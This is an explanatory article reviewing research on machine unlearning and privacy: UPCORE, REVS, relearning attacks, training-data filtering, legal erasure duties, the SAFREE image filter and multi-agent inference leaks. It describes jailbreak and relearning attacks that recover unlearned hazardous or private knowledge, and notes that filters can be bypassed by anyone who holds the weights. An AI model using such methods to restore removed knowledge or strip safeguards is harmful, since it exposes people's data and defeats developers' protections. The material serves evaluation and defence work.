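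The method is based on the observation that forget sets whose facts produced more varied hidden states left the model in worse condition after unlearning. Patil and colleagues sorted CounterFact facts into seven topics of around 400 facts each, such as the locations of certain places. They unlearned topics from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, for the same number of passes over the data. The correlation between the variance of the hidden states and the model's remaining usefulness was −0.71. The model's initial confidence in the facts didn't predict the damage, and neither did the similarity between their gradients (the directions in which training on them would move the weights) and those of a general-knowledge test.

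A plausible reason is that deleting varied facts requires more kinds of changes to the weights than deleting similar ones, and so disturbs more of the model's other knowledge. But there are only seven topics, and if the correlation rests on seven points, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 7% of the time. UPCORE provides better evidence by deliberately reducing the variance and checking whether the damage falls.

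### Leaving out the outliers

UPCORE has four steps:

1. Run the model on every item in the forget set and record a hidden state for each.
2. Use an Isolation Forest, a standard algorithm for finding outliers, to score how unusual each hidden state is.
3. Remove the 10% of items with the highest scores.
4. Unlearn the remaining 90% with any method that uses a forget set.

An Isolation Forest splits the data at random, again and again, until every point is on its own. A point far from the others usually ends up alone after a few splits, and a point in a dense cluster takes many. The outlier score of an item $d$ is

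$$\text{score}(d) = 2^{-h(d)/c(n)}$$

where $h(d)$ is the average number of splits it takes to isolate $d$, and $c(n)$ is the average number for a random tree with $n$ points. For 400 points, $c(n)$ is about 11. An item that takes 11 splits therefore scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.78.

Patil and colleagues tried UPCORE with three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted answers less likely. Refusal trains the model to decline to answer. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted answers as rejected responses and changes the model more slowly, to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent can cause.

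Comparing methods at a single point in unlearning can be misleading, because longer unlearning removes more but also does more damage, and a method can seem to do little damage only because it was stopped early. The authors therefore measured retained knowledge and forgetting after each pass over the data, plotted the first against the second, and reported the area under the curve (AUC). A larger area means the model kept more of its other knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. Forgetting is one minus the model's ROUGE score on the forget set, where ROUGE is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For CounterFact's one-token answers, ROUGE is close to plain accuracy.

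The next table gives these areas for CounterFact, neighborhood data and "model utility", an overall measure based on the probabilities the model gives to correct answers. The random subset is the same size as UPCORE's.

| Method | Neighborhood, full forget set | Neighborhood, random subset | Neighborhood, UPCORE | Utility, full forget set | Utility, random subset | Utility, UPCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
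| Gradient ascent | 0.568 | 0.558 | 0.608 | 0.343 | 0.353 | 0.387 |
| Refusal | 0.488 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.366 | 0.332 | 0.381 |
| NPO | 0.237 | 0.271 | 0.319 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.248 |

UPCORE did best with all three methods. It also beat a random subset of the same size, so the gain comes from choosing which facts to leave out, not just from unlearning fewer of them. The gains are modest, though, and with gradient ascent they were smaller on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers can run to several words. They also depend on the outlier detector. With either of two other standard detectors, the area for neighborhood data was slightly smaller than with no pruning. Pruning more than 10% brought no clear further benefit.

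The results are much more uneven when measured at a fixed point in unlearning. After ten passes of gradient ascent, utility was 0.350 with UPCORE, compared with 0.182 for the full forget set and 0.433 before unlearning, so UPCORE avoided about two-thirds of the loss. But the score on neighborhood data fell from 0.820 to 0.190 with UPCORE and to 0.144 with the full set, so UPCORE avoided only about 7% of that loss. A model that had unlearned the locations of some universities this way would probably also fail to say which country Rolls-Royce is headquartered in, one of the neighborhood questions. Stopping earlier would reduce the damage but leave more of the forget set in place.

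Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, describe a similar pattern when a classifier has to unlearn a whole class. The damage is concentrated in retained data close to what the model forgot, so average accuracy on the retained data hides it. Part of the difficulty may also come from unlearning directly from a pretrained model. According to *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026), this remains unstable, and first fine-tuning the model on the data it should forget makes the forgetting smoother and improves retention by 10–50%.

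### The people whose records UPCORE leaves out

Pruning is a drawback for people who have asked a company to delete their data. If 400 people ask and the company uses UPCORE, it will run the deletion on 360 of their records and skip the 40 that least resemble the others.

Most of the 40 people left out would still be protected. On the pruned CounterFact facts, the ROUGE score fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent, 0.127 with refusal and 0.231 with NPO. At those rates, the model would still give the right answer for about 2, 5 or 9 of the 40 people. Gradient ascent left a score of 0.017 on the forget set, so with that method the people left out would be only slightly less protected than those included.

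Unlearning would also affect the pruned records because it spreads to similar facts, which is also why it damages the neighborhood data so badly. The method has no way to distinguish a pruned record from a neighbor that should be kept. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) describes an even stronger effect on two other benchmarks. Unlearning 5% of the forget set, even a random 5%, worked about as well as unlearning all of it, though it may leave the model more vulnerable to relearning.

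It isn't clear that this would hold for personal records. The facts in a CounterFact topic are similar enough that a model that gets worse at locating universities will also get worse at locating the pruned ones. Two strangers' phone numbers have almost nothing in common, so there is little reason to expect that deleting one would also delete the other, unless the model stops answering questions about phone numbers altogether.

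UPCORE's main results also leave out the strongest attackers. UPCORE kept its advantage against paraphrases of the deleted facts and against jailbreak prompts, such as asking the model to imagine that it is a geography teacher, but these results include no whitebox attacks. The scores for pruned facts also count only the answer the model gives. In the 2024 study, the best attack recovered about twice as many facts with twenty guesses as with one, so a determined attacker would probably recover more than 2 of the 40 records.

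A company could check the pruned records afterwards and unlearn any that are still in the model. This would cause some of the damage that UPCORE avoids, though perhaps not much if only a couple of records need it. The authors don't report trying this.

Other researchers limit the damage by selecting words instead of whole records. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, unlearn only the critical tokens in the forget set and spare common ones such as pronouns. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain what comes next, because these tend to carry more information. Selecting words seems to suit individual deletion requests better, because the developer doesn't have to skip anyone's record.

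UPCORE also needs a forget set that has already been assembled. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, point out that a real request may come with only a few examples of the unwanted output. Their method uses the gradients of those examples to search the training data for what to unlearn and what to protect. In one test, they started with ten samples related to the Harry Potter books and searched for the rest among about 15,000 unrelated examples. Across two subjects and four unlearning methods, their selection method generally preserved more of the model's usefulness than an earlier gradient-based one, with comparable forgetting. But like UPCORE, it keeps only a compact forget set, so an algorithm would again determine whose records the developer unlearns directly.

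## Independent tests of deletion and protections that do not rely on it

The deletion paper first appeared in 2023, and by 2024 other researchers were using its attacks and defenses in their own experiments. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, objected that Patil and colleagues had tested their methods on facts that weren't sensitive. Ashuach and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B for real sensitive information and found that it had memorized 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses. They also trained the model to memorize made-up Social Security numbers.

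Their own method, also called REVS, edits individual neurons. It finds the neurons that most promote a token of the secret and uses the logit lens's matrix to convert each one into scores for the whole vocabulary. It then lowers that token's score and converts the result back. It does this only for the two rarest tokens in each secret, since an attacker needs the full sequence.

The table compares REVS with the two best defenses from the 2024 paper. A deletion score of 100 means that at least one of the two chosen tokens is no longer among the model's 100 most probable tokens. The last column gives the share of other memorized secrets that the model could still reproduce, as it was supposed to.

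| Data | Method | Deletion score | Other secrets kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | Max-Entropy | 69.8 | 20.2% |
| Email addresses | Head Projection | 64.3 | 20.4% |
| Email addresses | REVS | 59.7 | 65.7% |
| Web addresses | Max-Entropy | 32.9 | 8.1% |
| Web addresses | Head Projection | 26.3 | 7.3% |
| Web addresses | REVS | 78.2 | 30.9% |
| Social Security numbers | Max-Entropy | 5.2 | 1.4% |
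| Social Security numbers | Head Projection | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| Social Security numbers | REVS | 98.9 | 82.2% |

On email addresses, the older defenses suppressed the secrets slightly more than REVS did, but the model lost about four-fifths of the addresses it should have kept. On Social Security numbers, the older defenses deleted almost nothing and still destroyed nearly everything else. This may be partly because Ashuach and colleagues deleted many secrets together (50 at a time for the addresses), whereas Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time. Ashuach and colleagues also ran stricter versions of the logit-lens attacks, which read every layer and allow more candidates, and reported that REVS resisted extraction better than the alternatives.

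### Retraining on some facts to recover others

All of these attacks look for the secret in a model's outputs or hidden states. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether it is still in the weights, and began by defining what removal would mean. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights should look just as they would have if the true answer had been the other year. Formally, with $Y$ as the answer, $\theta$ as the original weights and $U$ as the unlearning process, the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

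$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimated it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Learning when one event happened shouldn't help a model date another. If retraining on the other facts still raises accuracy on the last fifth, the facts in that fifth were still in the weights, and the retraining undid whatever was hiding them.

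They tried this on Llama 3 with three unlearning methods, including RMU, which disrupts the model's hidden states on dangerous topics and tries to preserve them on others. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates how much was recovered, because the tests were multiple-choice and guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. With RMU, the facts came back even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

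The result was different for random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, close to chance, although RMU again failed. The researchers had originally reported that these facts could be recovered too, but their first dataset gave some people two different birthdays, and the result changed when they fixed the error. Many studies also test unlearning on invented facts taught by fine-tuning, and these tests may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

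Deeb and Roger didn't test ROME or MEMIT, and their attack may not suit single-fact edits. It works by undoing something the deletions have in common. Separate ROME edits may have little in common, so retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the attack could miss information if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

### Relearning since then

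More recent tests have mostly confirmed that unlearned knowledge is easy to recover. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, a small project from August 2026, took six versions of Llama 3 that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned them on maths problems. The RMU version's score on the biology questions rose from 28% to 69.5%, compared with 73% for the original model. The other five versions' scores also rose, but one had improved at everything, and two others produced incoherent text.

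Another result from the same project is a reason to be careful with such scores. After a different attack, the author read a sample of the answers that had changed from wrong to right, and the model's reasoning supported the right answer in only 40–47% of them. The pattern was similar in a smaller check after the maths training. However, the models' responses were also often self-contradictory on questions they had answered correctly all along, so some of this incoherence comes from the unlearning.

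*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that harmless training can bring back deleted knowledge when the new text has the same format as the deleted text. Training on different people or things in the same format restored the forgotten facts, but training on the same ones in a different format did not. If that holds generally, a company that deleted one customer's record from a model and later fine-tuned it on other customers' records in the same template could accidentally restore the first record. Patil and colleagues saw something related in their image-and-text study, where further training on unrelated data made deleted answers easier to extract.

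*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) partly conflicts with the maths result. Training on a few examples of the forgotten material, or of related material, fully restored it, while unrelated examples did not. The amount of training may explain the difference. The experiments are also relevant to the doubt about the Max-Entropy defense. In one group of unlearned models, the logit lens failed at every layer, yet attacks that changed the weights could still restore much of the knowledge.

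Some models resist relearning only because their general behaviour has collapsed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1. Two models unlearned with versions of RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material, but several of the models that regained little had already collapsed before the attack. A low relearning score therefore needs to be paired with a check on general ability, much as Patil and colleagues paired attack success with damage to the model.

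There has been some progress against relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's attack to compare methods that had forgotten equally well. Adding its technique to existing methods reduced how much information came back. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than older methods, though not as well as retraining. But relearning still weakened *BLADE* (2026), another new method.

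The best result so far is probably in *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026). The attacker retrained each model on a tenth of the forget set. With one version of the method, the forgotten answers stayed almost as hard to extract as they were from a model that had never trained on them. Researchers usually have such a model for comparison only when the facts came from a small fine-tuning set, where Deeb and Roger found unlearning easier. The same test on facts from pretraining would be useful.

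### Keeping information out of the training data

Patil and colleagues ranked editing a model ahead of changing its training data, but they did not test changing the data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for knowledge related to biological weapons. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two words from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, had a small classifier check the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

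They then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas attackers can typically undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's hidden states on harmful topics. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

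Filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not much for a determined attacker, and that getting good data may be harder. The dataset they used and its test questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

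For dangerous topics that a developer can name before training, this is fairly strong evidence against Patil and colleagues' ranking, though the study compared filtering with circuit breaking and did not test ROME or MEMIT. The evidence applies much less to personal data, because a developer can put virology on a blocklist before training but can't know who will ask for deletion afterwards. Filtering also seems to work less well for toxic behaviour, which Patil and colleagues also wanted to delete. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up from almost any text.

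### What a legal duty to delete might require

Privacy law is also most concerned with requests that arrive after training. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article in a Columbia law review, argue that approximate unlearning often lacks the precision to fully satisfy the GDPR's right to erasure. They recommend that companies reserve filters for everyday safety and use exact or certified methods for legally significant requests, because these methods leave a record that can withstand an audit.

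By that standard, the edits in the 2024 paper would not be enough for a formal erasure request, even with the best defense, because editing has no guarantee. The recommendation leads back toward retraining, which editing was meant to avoid because of its cost. Hutson and colleagues soften this with a principle of proportionality, under which a regulator could order targeted unlearning for a minor violation and the deletion of an entire model for a serious one.

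They also doubt that even technically perfect unlearning would always achieve the law's purpose. A model could behave exactly as if it had never seen someone's data and still produce outputs that identify them, because of patterns it learned from other data. Neither retraining nor editing solves this problem of latent information.

### SAFREE: changing the prompt instead of the model

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024), with Patil as third author, describes a filter meant to stop image generators such as Stable Diffusion from producing nudity, violence or a particular artist's style. The filter doesn't try to delete anything from the model and leaves its weights unchanged. The researchers argued that methods that change the weights are slow to adapt to new concepts and can make unrelated images worse.

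An image generator of this kind first converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the embeddings. SAFREE intervenes in both stages.

First, someone lists phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "pornography" for nudity. The embeddings of these phrases form the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{C}$, and together they span an unsafe region of the embedding space. The projection onto that region is

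$$P_{\mathcal{C}} = \mathcal{C}\left(\mathcal{C}^{\top}\mathcal{C}\right)^{-1}\mathcal{C}^{\top}$$

To find the offending words, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the rest into $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$, and measures how far that average lies from the unsafe region:

$$\left\lVert (I - P_{\mathcal{C}})\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i} \right\rVert$$

If removing a token moves the prompt away from the region, that token had brought it closer. SAFREE flags a token when the prompt without it is more than 1% farther from the region than the average distance when each of the other tokens is removed. This can catch prompts that contain no obviously unsafe word, including the gibberish that some automated attacks produce.

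SAFREE removes the part of each flagged token's embedding that lies in the unsafe region, then projects the rest back into the space spanned by the prompt's own embeddings. It leaves the other tokens unchanged. It doesn't delete the flagged tokens because that would disrupt the sentence and spoil the picture.

The filter then sets how many of the noise-removal steps use the altered prompt. This number increases with how much the prompt was changed, but the published settings keep it between 5 and 9. During those steps, SAFREE also compares the image features produced by the original and altered prompts. Low-frequency features carry overall layout, style and colour, and SAFREE weakens some of them where the altered prompt has made them stronger.

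The next table shows how often five sets of prompts produced nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The MACE method retrains the weights. The last two rows measure how well images for ordinary prompts match their descriptions, and higher scores are better.

| Test | No protection | SAFREE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 38.4% | 14.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
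| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 58.5% | 18.3% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 28.2% | 17.6% |
| CLIP score | 31.3 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| TIFA score | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.711 |

SAFREE barely affected ordinary images, and it was safer on all five tests than the other methods that don't change the model's weights. But MACE, which does change them, blocked more on every test, and one set of attack prompts still got past SAFREE more than half the time. SAFREE worked moderately well at removing an artist's style. An AI judge recognized Van Gogh in 35% of the filtered images, down from 95%, but its accuracy on other artists also fell, from 95% to 85%. The filter also slows generation. An image takes about 10 seconds, compared with about 7 for most of the edited models.

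Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE against attacks made through the prompt. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need a clever prompt, because SAFREE is extra code that runs alongside the model. They can leave it out and run the original Stable Diffusion, with everything it learned. The same weakness led Patil and colleagues to argue for editing. SAFREE makes more sense for a company that keeps control of its model, or for users who want the filter themselves. The paper's example is a person with post-traumatic stress disorder who finds pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing, and who has no reason to switch the filter off.

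### Private facts that no single model holds

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* describes secrets that no single model holds, whereas deletion and filtering both assume that one does. Each of several AI agents has a table of harmless records, and an attacker questions them one after another. One agent matches customer numbers to names, another matches customer numbers to purchases, and a third has insurance claims. Together, their answers reveal that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, so he may be worried about his heart.

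Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios, covering both private facts and harmless ones that a legitimate user might want to piece together in the same way. They gave the attacker, Qwen3-32B, a correct plan for what to ask, so the results come close to a worst case. They compared several ways for the agents to decide whether to answer:

- **Plain reasoning:** the agent thinks step by step about its own records.
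- **List and history:** it also gets a list of fragments that are sensitive in combination, and remembers earlier questions.
- **Theory of mind:** it also estimates what the questioner already knows and could work out from the answer.
- **Self-voting:** one agent votes several times, and a single vote to block is enough.
- **Group voting:** the agents pool their histories of questions and answers, then all vote, and again one vote blocks.

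Each cell below gives the share of sensitive scenarios blocked, followed by the share of legitimate ones that succeeded.

| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| List and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
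| Group voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With plain reasoning, Qwen and Gemini showed no sign of distinguishing the two kinds of request. For Qwen, the attacker and legitimate users both succeeded 68.9% of the time, and the two rates were also identical for Gemini. Theory of mind reasoning blocked far more attacks, up to 97%, but also interfered with legitimate work, especially with Gemini.

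The authors conclude that group voting gives the best balance. It had the highest average of the two rates on Gemini, at 79.8%, but self-voting was slightly ahead on Qwen, and on GPT-5 a single agent with the list and history did about as well. With so few scenarios, gaps of about a point could easily be due to chance. Group voting has a clearer advantage in consistency, since it blocked at least 86% on every model while letting through about two-thirds or more of legitimate requests.

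All the defenses except plain reasoning start with the list of sensitive combinations, which a real organization would often not know in advance. Group voting also creates a pooled history that brings together the fragments the agents were supposed to keep apart, so anyone who obtained it would no longer need to question the agents.

John's case shows why the authors criticize editing and unlearning for focusing on single models. Every model could pass a perfect deletion test for his health worries, since none ever held that information. Deleting one of the fragments would break the chain of inference, but each agent has its fragment for a reason. The insurance agent, for example, can't handle claims without the claims records.
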